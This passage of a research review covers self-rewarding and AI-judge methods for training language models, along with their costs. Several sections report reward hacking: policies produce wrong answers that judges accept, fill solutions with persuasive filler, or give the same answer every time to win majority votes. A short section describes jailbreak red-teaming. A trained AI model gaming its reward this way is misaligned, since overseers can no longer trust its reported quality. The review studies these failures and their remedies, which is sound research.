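Yuan and colleagues' procedure directly trains the model only to answer, so any improvement in its judging is incidental. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step that trains the judging directly. Suppose the model scores Summary 1 of the kitten post several times, giving it a 5 in one judgment and a 3 in another. The same model then compares two of these judgments and picks the one that applies the scoring instructions more accurately. The winning and losing judgments form a pair for DPO, just as winning and losing answers do.

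The starting model was Llama 3 8B Instruct. In each of four rounds, it wrote seven answers per prompt and judged each one 11 times. To keep answers from getting longer, the researchers chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser. With GPT-4 as the only grader, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, rose from 20.6% to 29.1%.

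Most of this gain doesn't depend on the new step. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.3% on Arena-Hard. Each Arena-Hard score is uncertain by about two points either way.

It is also unclear how much the models improved at judging. Each model picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 then checked the choice. After four rounds, the model with judging practice agreed with GPT-4 64.5% of the time and the one without it 64.4%, although the difference had been larger in earlier rounds. On a separate set of 170 pairs, the figures were 57.4% and 53.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement didn't last.

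The model's judgments of its own judgments soon became biased. It preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those preferences taught it to give almost everything a high score, and its average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. It also increasingly favored judgments shown in one position. The researchers trained the model's judging skill only in the first two rounds and trained only its answers in the last two.

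### A changing judge and a frozen one

Ye and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of whether the judge should change during training. They trained Qwen3-32B on medical questions with physician-written rubrics, in one run with a frozen copy of the model as the judge and in another with the current policy. The table gives scores on 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions held out from training.

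| Model | Score from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen copy as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as judge | 0.486 |
| Trained with itself as judge, more random sampling of verdicts | 0.500 |

Training with a frozen judge produced most of the improvement. Letting the judge change added four to five points, but Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. The improvement over the untrained model is far too large to be due to chance.

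GPT-4.1 did all the grading in the table, using rubrics of the same kind as those in training. HealthBench provides a better check of the judge's own skill, because it includes physicians' verdicts on whether answers meet particular criteria. Qwen3-32B's agreement with the physicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.670 before training and 0.675 after training with the frozen judge. It stayed at about that level when the model judged itself. However, Qwen3-32B graded leniently, giving its own answers from before training 0.288 on the difficult questions, almost twice the score from GPT-4.1.

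Completeness and attention to context improved most, while answers became less concise and harder to read. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' earlier finding that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Rubrics may also explain why self-judging worked so well here, as with the small judge in *Grad2Reward*. The result has not been tested outside medicine. The smaller Qwen3-8B was less stable, and one of its runs, which combined self-judging with practice on GPT-4.1's verdicts, broke down into repetitive text after about 600 steps.

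### A theorem about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding converges under certain conditions. In their version the model never reads or grades an answer. The reward is the log-probability of writing it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes $n$ pairs of answers, and a variant of DPO fits the next policy to their rewards. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and no sampling error, the best next policy is $\pi_t$ with every probability raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1. For example, the correct total in the problem about Randy's pictures is 41, but a policy might answer 31 with probability 0.40, 41 with 0.35 and 36 with 0.25. If $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. After three rounds they are 0.73,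 0.25 and 0.02, so the policy has become much more confident in the wrong answer, 31.

Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the final policy gives its own likeliest answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. After $T$ rounds, the share of failures is at most, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + s^{-(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right) \qquad\text{with}\quad s = 1+\sqrt{nc}$$

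The error therefore falls as one over the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of pairs per round halves the first term. The second term depends on the starting model through $\kappa_0$, the average of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is 0.001 on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 1,000. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, each extra round divides it by about 3.3.

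The proof assumes that the most likely answer has a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt in every round, and that its log-probability exceeds the second most likely answer's by at least $\gamma$. It also assumes that the KL penalty is weak, with $\beta$ no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that the set of policies training can reach includes the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective.

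The first assumption is hard to meet for long answers. If the likeliest answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and $n$ must be well above 38,000 for the bound to be useful. The definition of $c$ also weakens the result about the starting model. Since $c$ covers both the starting model and the later ones, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, and the term that shrinks with extra rounds is never larger than the one that remains. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound, and a starting model that gives its likeliest answers low probability still affects it through $c$.

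The larger limitation is that "improvement" in the theorem means concentrating the policy's probability on its most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. By this definition, the policy that moved from 40% to 73% on the answer 31 improved. Fu and colleagues also describe their theory as consistent with Yuan and colleagues' results, which they interpret as large early gains followed by a plateau. But that experiment used written judgments as the reward, and its two gains on AlpacaEval 2, of 5.4 and 5.1 points, show no plateau.

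### More accepted answers, no more correct ones

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests whether a model's answers become more correct when it trains on its own written verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K word problems and judged its answers without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train it on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer, in two rounds of 128 questions with four answers each. On 1,319 held-out problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three random seeds, while the share that were correct barely changed, from 20.9% to 20.2%.

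For this main result, Zhou turned off Qwen3-4B's thinking mode and required a short answer in a fixed format. The model can solve about 93% of these problems when it can reason at length, but Zhou used these restrictions to keep its accuracy low deliberately, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. Few developers would train a mathematics model this way, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

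The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy follows from three numbers. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

and subtracting the accuracy gives

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t)$$

Accepting wrong answers widens the gap between the pass rate and accuracy, and rejecting right answers narrows it. During training, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 65.1% to 90.6% for wrong answers, but only from 96.4% to 96.5% for right ones. Almost all of the rise in the pass rate therefore came from wrong answers. With an accuracy of 0.20, the pass rate after training is 0.20 × 0.965 + 0.80 × 0.906, or about 0.92, and the gap is 0.72. The acceptance rates come from the seed with the mildest effect, so the result is slightly below the three-seed average.

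A more lenient judge could have caused this without any change in the answers. To check, Zhou took a subset of 128 problems and had the original judge, frozen, grade answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so padding wasn't the reason. They were tidy, but their arithmetic was wrong.

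A control run with the answer key as the reward left the gap almost unchanged, which confirms that the self-judgments caused the inflation. But even with these perfect rewards, the policy's accuracy rose by only about three points, so its flat accuracy under self-judging is weak evidence that a model can't learn from its own judgments.

### The ceiling on the gap

A pass rate can't exceed 1, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed one minus the accuracy. The gap can reach 0.80 for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 0.10 for one that is right 90% of the time. Zhou calls this a falsifiable bound, but for current accuracy it follows from arithmetic and would hold for any judge. How close each experiment came to the bound is the informative result.

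| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder variants of GSM8K, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The ceiling in the table uses accuracy before training, so it holds only if accuracy doesn't fall. With Wang's same-size judge, accuracy fell from 61% to 43% while acceptance reached 99%. The gap between them was therefore 56 points, above the ceiling of 39.

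The gap in the third row is small because there were few wrong answers to accept, not because the judge had become reliable. After training, it still accepted 54% of them. The same policy and judge could produce a much larger gap on harder problems. The result also comes from a single run.

The effect varied between runs and between models. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise significantly in the other two. In those three runs, accuracy hardly changed, but the model went from accepting 54% of wrong answers to accepting between 75% and 82%. The effect was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start. A developer who tries this method would benefit from first measuring, on labelled examples, how often the model accepts its own wrong answers.

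### Errors that pass other judges

An outside judge should catch answers that exploit a weakness specific to one model. Zhou gave the Qwen3-4B policy's answers to four other judges, with no further training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
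| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Self-preference can't explain this, because judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers. The effect transferred only partly, though, with acceptance rising by 9 points for Llama and by 26 for the policy's own judge.

Requiring judges from three model families to agree helped with existing answers but failed as a training reward. When the policy was trained on answers that all three judges accepted, the share of its wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had learned to make errors that judges in general tend to miss, much like the shared errors that caused Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles to fail.

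### Answering before judging

The most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer first. Zhou had initially told the judge to solve the problem independently and reject any answer it was unsure of, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. In the next version, the judge had to write "My answer:" and a result before comparing, and the policy's answer passed only if it matched that result. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

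If the judge solves each problem independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making exactly the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. A judge that solves 93% of the problems can therefore accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The 71.9% false-positive rate is far above that limit, which suggests that the answer being judged influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

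Zhou also tried an even stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three seeds. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, but it had barely changed with the answer key either.

Part of the benefit may come from extra reasoning. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first had reasoning turned on and a limit of 2,048. Testing an ordinary judge with the same limit would show how much committing to an answer first adds.

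The remedy also needs a judge that can solve the task and answers that software can compare. In a test on programming problems, Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs per problem and judge them itself, this time reasoning at length. Choosing a program the judge liked rather than a random one raised the real success rate only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the real success rate from 20 to 59 points. Suppressed reasoning therefore doesn't fully explain over-acceptance, although this test involved selection and no training. When the judge had to commit to its own solution before judging, the gap after selection grew to 64 points for the 1.7B judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong, but fell from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge.

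### When self-judging raises accuracy

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, got a very different result on the same mathematics benchmark. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote solutions, and the current version of the model then judged them. The reward was the log of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the answer to "Is the answer correct?". Accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90% and, over six trials, closely followed the accuracy of a run that used the answer key. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge worked about as well.

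Self-judging can therefore work even when the model's accuracy starts low. This policy began with nearly as much room for a gap as Zhou's, but much more room to learn. It could write out its reasoning, and training with the answer key raised its accuracy by about 60 points, compared with three in Zhou's setup. Some of that gain may have been easy, such as learning to put the final answer where the software looks for it.

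With longer training, accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the scores of four different judge models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Giving the judge the correct answer on 10% of the prompts prevented it, and when the judge had the answer on only 1% of them, accuracy slipped slightly. This is probably the most practical finding in this group of experiments for a developer who can label a few hundred problems.

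Self-judging also does well when checking is much easier than solving. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution takes a search to find but only a little arithmetic to check. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit its own verdicts and they became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to more than 80%. The base version was far more sensitive to the wording of the judging prompt and succeeded with only one of the two prompts tested.

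Zhou's experiment, in which self-rewarding failed, is compatible with Fu and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that it works. A policy can become more confident in its likeliest answers, as the theorem predicts, while the share of those answers that are correct stays at 20%. The two results also involve different rewards, so neither tests the other. The theorem would guarantee accuracy only if one also assumed that the likeliest answer is usually right. That assumption may be reasonable for a strong model on familiar problems, but it is least safe on the hard problems for which developers lack answer keys.

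### Majority votes and confidence

Some methods reward a policy using its own answers without asking it to judge them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the policy answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. If five of eight solutions to the problem about Randy end in the wrong answer, 31, and three end in 41, the five wrong solutions earn the reward. Other methods, like the one in Fu and colleagues' theorem, reward answers based on how confidently the policy wrote them.

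He et al. compared one majority-vote reward and four confidence rewards. Training with the majority vote matched training with the answer key at first, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, this collapse came after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided it, apparently because the policy changed too little to lose its general ability. Among the confidence rewards, multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favoured short answers, and two other formulas led to repetition because repeated text is easy to predict.

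With a majority vote, the policy can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two solutions from a Qwen2.5-3B policy that did this on science questions. In both, the reasoning reaches the correct result, but the final answer is 0. The vote misses this mismatch because it counts only final answers, though a judge that read the solutions might have noticed it.

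Training on majority votes can work even though the votes often reward wrong answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at the whole batch of prompts. A prompt's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers, because every update changes weights that all the prompts share. Mistaken votes on different prompts tend to push those weights in unrelated directions and cancel out. In one batch, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels also left the direction of the update intact, but the direction changed when the same share was reversed by a single rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones.

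The cancellation protects only partially, and training with the answer key still ended with better results. But it may explain why a judge with a few systematic errors can do more harm than a vote that is often wrong.

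## What each method costs

A majority vote takes almost no compute once the policy has written its answers, because software only has to count them. A judge has to process every answer, and many judges also write out their reasoning. Developers who distil a reward model use a large model once to collect labels, then use the smaller reward model in every training run. With a directly prompted judge or self-rewarding, they have to repeat the full judging work in each run.

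### The price of a label

In 2023 Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for one pair of summaries cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 supplied the labels in their experiments. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the written explanation 61. GPT-4 cost 3 cents per thousand input tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens, and the model had to see each pair in both orders. In dollars, that makes

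$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{0.06}{1000}\right) \approx 0.057$$

The estimate for human labels uses Google Cloud's annotation prices, which averaged about 11 cents per 50 words. A post and its two summaries had 304 words, or about six 50-word units. At these prices, labelling all 92,000 pairs would have cost about $5,300 with GPT-4 and $61,600 with people. The estimate leaves out annotator training, higher pay for experts and the work of setting up AI labelling.

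The AI figure may also be too low. The model reads the prompt twice for each order, once to write its explanation and once to choose, but the calculation seems to include only one reading. Including both gives about 11 cents, still a sixth of the human price.

Prices per token have changed since then and differ widely between models, so it is more useful to keep them as variables. With $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ as the prices in dollars per million tokens, the original calculation becomes

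$$\frac{1660\,p_{\text{in}} + 122\,p_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

At example prices of 5 dollars per million input tokens and 25 dollars per million output tokens, a label costs 1.1 cents if the judge writes 61 tokens for each order of the answers. Cheaper models reduce this much further. Xie and colleagues paid about 0.06 cents per verdict with GPT-4o, though each verdict covered only one criterion for one answer. But current judges often reason at much greater length. If the judge writes 1,000 tokens for each order, a label costs 5.8 cents at the same prices, almost exactly what it cost in 2023.

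Generating more reasoning doesn't always improve the labels. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each order of the two responses and averaged the resulting preferences, which takes 32 explanations per pair instead of two. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

### How many judgments a run needs

In Lee and colleagues' setup, labelling takes 184,000 verdicts, while a live judge scores about five times as many summaries, roughly 935,000, over the eight passes through the training posts.

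The difference in cost is smaller, because the live judge reads only one summary at a time and writes no explanation. If its prompt had about 450 tokens, which is a guess, scoring would have cost around $12,600 per run at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with $5,300 for all the labels.

Simple scores take the least compute of any kind of live judgment. The table shows how the 935,000 calls would change under more demanding methods if the policy wrote the same number of summaries.

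| What the judge does | Calls per summary | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one score | 1 | 935,000 |
| Checks ten rubric criteria separately | 10 | 9.4 million |
| Compares all pairs in groups of eight, in one order | 3.5 | 3.3 million |
| Compares all pairs in groups of eight, in both orders | 7 | 6.5 million |
| Compares the same pairs in both orders on each of ten criteria | 70 | 65 million |

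Comparing every pair in a group of $G$ answers in both orders takes $G(G-1)$ calls, or $G-1$ per answer, so the number of calls per answer grows with the size of the group. Comparing each answer with a few fixed references instead keeps that number constant.

Ten calls about the same answer can take less than ten times the compute of one, because most of the prompt is the same each time and serving software can store the processed text and reuse it. Checking the whole rubric in one call takes even less compute, but it can produce many more tied rewards, as happened with Qwen2.5-3B.

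Reasoning makes each call longer but doesn't add calls. Liu and colleagues trained their best judges on reasoning that averaged about 980 tokens. At that length, 935,000 judgments produce 916 million output tokens. With the example prices above and a 450-token prompt, the cost of judging for the run rises from about $2,100 to $25,000.

A panel of judges multiplies the cost again, sometimes for little benefit. In *OSReward*, a majority vote among three strong judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Longer thinking helped weak judges by a few points but hardly helped the strongest.

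### Cost over several runs

Few projects train a policy only once. Developers repeat runs to test settings, compare random seeds or recover from a collapse, and a reward model can serve all of them if the task stays the same. Let $K$ be the number of runs, $N$ the number of answers the policy writes in each, and $P$ the cost of a run without any judging. For a distilled reward model, $L$ is the cost of the labels, $T$ the cost of training on them and $d$ the cost of scoring one answer. The total is

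$$C_{\text{distilled}} = L + T + K\,(P + N d)$$

A directly prompted judge has no such one-time cost, but each answer costs $j$, including every criterion, comparison and repeated vote:

$$C_{\text{prompted}} = K\,(P + N j)$$

Self-rewarding may need some examples to teach the policy to judge, at a cost of $E$, and then costs $s$ per answer:

$$C_{\text{self}} = E + K\,(P + N s)$$

Setting the first two totals equal gives the number of runs at which distillation has paid for itself:

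$$K^{*} = \frac{L + T}{N\,(j - d)}$$

In the summarisation example, the labels cost 5,300 dollars and a live GPT-4 judge cost 12,600 dollars per run, so $K^{*}$ is about 0.4, excluding the cost of the reward model. Distillation would probably have been cheaper from the first run.

The formula assumes that the reward model stays usable across runs. If developers have to collect new labels and retrain it for every run, $L$ and $T$ become repeated costs. Distillation then saves money only if relabelling and retraining cost less than $N(j-d)$ per run, however many runs they do.

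### DecomposeRL

Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to check factual claims by splitting each into questions, answering them from a document and giving a verdict. The live judge, Qwen3-32B, needed about 13 calls to score an attempt with three questions. One call tests whether the answers together lead to the right verdict, and three repeat the test with a different answer left out each time. The other nine check, for each question, whether the document can answer it, whether it asks only one thing, and whether the policy's answer is faithful to the document. The policy made eight attempts at each of 5,464 claims in each of two passes, so a run could take more than 1.1 million calls.

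With this judge, a run took 120 hours on two Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, or 240 GPU-hours. One GPU trained the policy and the other ran the judge. Roy Dipta and colleagues then replaced the judge with eight small classifiers that share a 400-million-parameter text model. Training the classifiers took about 24 GPU-hours. They fitted on the same GPU as the policy, and a run took 48 hours.

One run takes 72 GPU-hours with the classifiers, 24 for training them and 48 for the run itself, and 240 with the large judge. The break-even point is therefore 24 / (240 − 48), or an eighth of a run. Over twelve runs, fewer than the paper reports, the totals are 600 and 2,880 GPU-hours. Another passage in the paper puts an ordinary run at about 48 hours on four GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. Using that figure instead of 240 would raise the break-even point only to a sixth of a run.

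These totals leave out the computation needed to produce the labels. The classifiers were trained on verdicts that Qwen3-32B had produced in earlier work, with between 1,200 and 250,000 examples per task. A developer without existing labels would have to generate them. If that took one full run with the large judge, the one-time setup would take 264 GPU-hours and the classifiers would break even after about 1.4 runs. This estimate is cautious, because the labelling run would also produce a trained policy. Whether or not the labels are counted, the classifiers save computation by the second run that uses them.

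With the cheaper reward, average accuracy on nine familiar benchmarks fell from 86.3% to 85.8%, and the scores on two unfamiliar ones fell by 1.5 and 0.6 points. Differences this small could be noise, because each figure seems to come from a single run.

### When a live judge adds little

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller overhead for models trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several rounds. Training took 8.8 hours on four GPUs without a judge, and 11.7 hours, a third longer, with gpt-oss-120b as a live judge on a fifth GPU. Total GPU time, including the judge's, rose by two thirds, from 35.2 to 58.5 GPU-hours.

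The judge had a narrower role than in DecomposeRL. The reward still came from comparing the final answer with a reference. The judge only decided which search rounds in a successful attempt had found something new and reasoned correctly, and those rounds got more of the credit. Successful attempts contained about 15,800 search rounds over the whole run, compared with about a million calls in DecomposeRL.

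Distillation would have saved little compute here. Even a reward model that used no compute could not have saved more than 23.3 GPU-hours per run, so classifiers that took 24 GPU-hours to train would not have made up for their training time until the second run. There is also little waiting time to save when judging runs in parallel with other work. Xie and colleagues' 10.7-fold difference in judging time, for instance, made the whole run only about a quarter longer.

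### When a live judge is too expensive

Judging agents costs more because the judge has more to read. In *OSReward*, each judge received the full text of an agent's reasoning and actions on a computer, along with its last five screenshots. At list prices from May 2026, one pass over the 1,019 recorded attempts cost 45 dollars with GPT-5.5 and about 100 dollars with Claude Opus 4.8. That is 4 to 10 cents per verdict, even though the models have become much cheaper per token since Lee and colleagues made their estimate.

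A small training run needs far more verdicts than a test does. With 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, the judge must assess 51,200 attempts. *OSReward* estimates that this would cost about 2,300 dollars with GPT-5.5 and 4,000 dollars with Claude Opus 4.8. The 4,000-dollar figure implies about 80 dollars per pass over the test set, so one of the two Claude figures must be rough. OS-Shepherd-9B, a judge that the researchers trained, would cost about 68 dollars.

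OS-Shepherd was trained on 321,631 verdicts from stronger judges. If each cost as much as a live verdict, the labels alone would cost as much as the judging for more than six runs judged live. A single team with one small project would therefore not save money by building a judge like this. But OS-Shepherd is openly available, so other teams can use it without paying for the labels.

The saving comes with a loss of accuracy. OS-Shepherd-9B judged 86.1% of attempts correctly, compared with 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a harder subset, the scores were 60.2% and 69.7%. Human labels are not a realistic substitute at this scale, because labelling and reviewing the 1,019 attempts took about 800 hours of work, or 47 minutes per attempt.

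### Why self-rewarding still costs money

Self-rewarding removes the need to buy verdicts from a provider. If the judge is the current policy, there is also no need to keep a second model in memory, because the software that generates answers already has the right weights loaded. A frozen copy of the policy would need its own space in memory.

In self-rewarding, the policy still has to read and judge every answer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, for example, used 77 judgments for every seven answers. Judging uses the same chips that could be generating new answers, so it makes the training run longer instead of adding a separate bill.

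With self-rewarding, judging takes more computation as the policy grows, because the computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for that token. A 32-billion-parameter policy that judges itself therefore needs about eight times as much computation per token as a 4-billion-parameter judge. Doubling the size of the policy roughly doubles the computation needed to check whether an answer mentions a particular symptom, even though the check is no harder. With the other two methods, developers can train a larger policy and keep the same small judge.

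A self-judging policy can need more computation per token than a separate judge with many more parameters. The model gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. As a judge, it needs less computation per token than an 8-billion-parameter policy that uses all its parameters, although it takes up far more memory.

### Serving, waiting and changing models

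A live judge also has to keep up with training. Lee and colleagues used batches of 128 summaries, so 935,000 summaries would take about 7,300 updates. Waiting five seconds per update for the last verdict would add about ten hours to the run. More judging servers would shorten the wait but cost more, and they would sit idle during generation and weight updates.

Agents make the timing harder because their attempts are long and uneven. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeekJudge* that the policy's chips are idle while a computer carries out each action, but the judge usually starts only after the attempt has ended. They moved part of the judging into these gaps. As soon as an action's screenshots arrive, their system writes down what the agent clicked and what changed on the screen. When the attempt ends, the judge works from this text and looks again only at the screenshots it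 needs. If judging takes three minutes and two of them fit into the gaps, the extra wait falls to one minute, though the amount of computation stays the same.

This requires a server that can receive steps from many attempts out of order and reassemble them, which takes engineering work that a GPU-hour total doesn't include. But hand-written success checks also take work. Wan and colleagues note that each new application needs its own code to read the result, and that an update to the application can break that code.

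Storing a judge's verdicts reduces cost and makes rewards more consistent. Roy Dipta and colleagues ran their judge without random sampling and saved each response, so an identical prompt received the same reward after a restart without another call. Without such precautions, a judge can contradict itself. *OSReward* repeated the same judgments with some randomness, and 6% to 9% of verdicts changed.

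A provider can also change the judge. Lee and colleagues warn that others may not be able to reproduce their results exactly, because Google's public PaLM 2 models may change. With a distilled reward model, this risk mostly ends once the labels are complete. With a live judge, an update during a run can change which answers earn the most reward, and the run can become impossible to repeat if the provider withdraws the model. Developers can avoid this by running an open model with fixed weights on their own machines. If they depend on a provider, they can have the judge rescore the same 500 stored answers every day to detect changes. Over 30 days, this would add only 15,000 calls to the 935,000.

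## What developers report using, and for which tasks

Developers' technical reports show which kinds of AI feedback companies have used on large models. They are weak evidence that one method works better than another, because developers seldom publish a second run that differs only in the source of the reward. Many developers also don't say where a reward model's labels came from, so outsiders can't tell a distilled reward model from one trained on human preferences.

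### Harmlessness and conduct under written rules

OpenAI developed deliberative alignment to make its o-series reasoning models follow written safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It prompted a model with safety-related requests and the relevant part of its safety specification, and had the model reason about the rules before answering. A reward model with access to the specification filtered the results. OpenAI deleted the specification from the prompts before fine-tuning on these examples, so the model had to learn the rules without seeing them in the prompt.

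The same reward model then scored new answers during reinforcement learning, again with access to the specification. According to BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment*, the reward model received the request and the final answer but not the reasoning of the model being trained. A model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to write whatever reasoning gets a high score.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user encoded a request for a payment method that the police couldn't trace, and told the model not to print the decoded message. The o1 model decoded the request in its reasoning, recognised the trick, recalled the rule against helping with illegal acts and refused.

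In Constitutional AI, the judge receives the principles, but the policy has to learn them from its rewards. OpenAI argues that this wastes data and leaves the model uncertain about borderline cases. Shan and Shao group Constitutional AI with OpenAI's method because both use fixed principles. However, OpenAI selected the text according to the category of request, so its criteria were somewhat more specific than a constitution.

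OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the reward model for this task or only prompted it, so the judge could belong to either category. A judge that reads the rules should be easier to update, since developers can edit a rule without collecting new labels.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models differ in many other ways, and o1 had been fine-tuned on the rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much the judge contributed. It also doesn't show how OpenAI trains its current models.

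The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a judge for safety in a different way. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a process in which people write seed prompts about risks such as fraud and violence, and an attack model disguises them, for example as role-play. The target model answers, and a judge uses a rubric to decide whether the attack succeeded. Moonshot lists this under "verifiable rewards" even though the verdict comes from a model, so "verifiable" in such a report doesn't necessarily mean that there is an answer key or a test.

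### General helpfulness

Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, is one of the best-documented large models trained with self-rewarding. Moonshot taught it to judge answers during fine-tuning, using public and internal preference data. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, then ranked them itself by comparing them in pairs.

The critic uses general criteria for all answers, rubrics that Moonshot's staff write for particular kinds of request, and rules against known tricks. Unless Moonshot makes a criterion mandatory, the critic may weigh it against its own preferences. This lets the critic handle unusual requests, but it also means the written criteria don't fully determine the reward.

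Moonshot keeps the critic accurate by training it on tasks with checkable results. Suppose the policy writes two solutions to the problem about Randy's pictures, one ending in 31 and the other in 41. The answer key shows that 41 is correct, so an update can teach the critic to prefer that solution. Moonshot repeats this throughout training with the policy's latest answers, so the critic also learns from the kinds of mistakes the policy currently makes. The report doesn't specify the loss function or how often these updates happen.

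Rentschler and Roberts' experiment supports part of this idea, since giving a self-judging model the correct answer on 10% of prompts prevented its collapse. But their model judged the same kind of problem that the answers covered. Moonshot expects practice on checkable tasks to also improve judgments of advice and stories. That may happen if the critic learns to read more carefully, but it can't learn from math answers whether a story is dull. Moonshot doesn't publish a run without the critic updates, so it's unclear how much the updates help.

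Two other features of the training may limit reward hacking. Moonshot cuts off answers that exceed a token budget and penalises them, so the policy can't keep raising its reward by writing longer answers. Its algorithm also subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify tiny differences in score the way GRPO does.

The Chinese company DeepSeek also has its model judge itself. Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 says about training platforms* and *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) both report that DeepSeek-V4 uses no conventional reward models on tasks that are hard to check. The policy judges the answers, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its writing. The outcome should depend heavily on what the judgments are trained to match. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a model trained on its own preferences between judgments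 soon gave almost every answer a high score.

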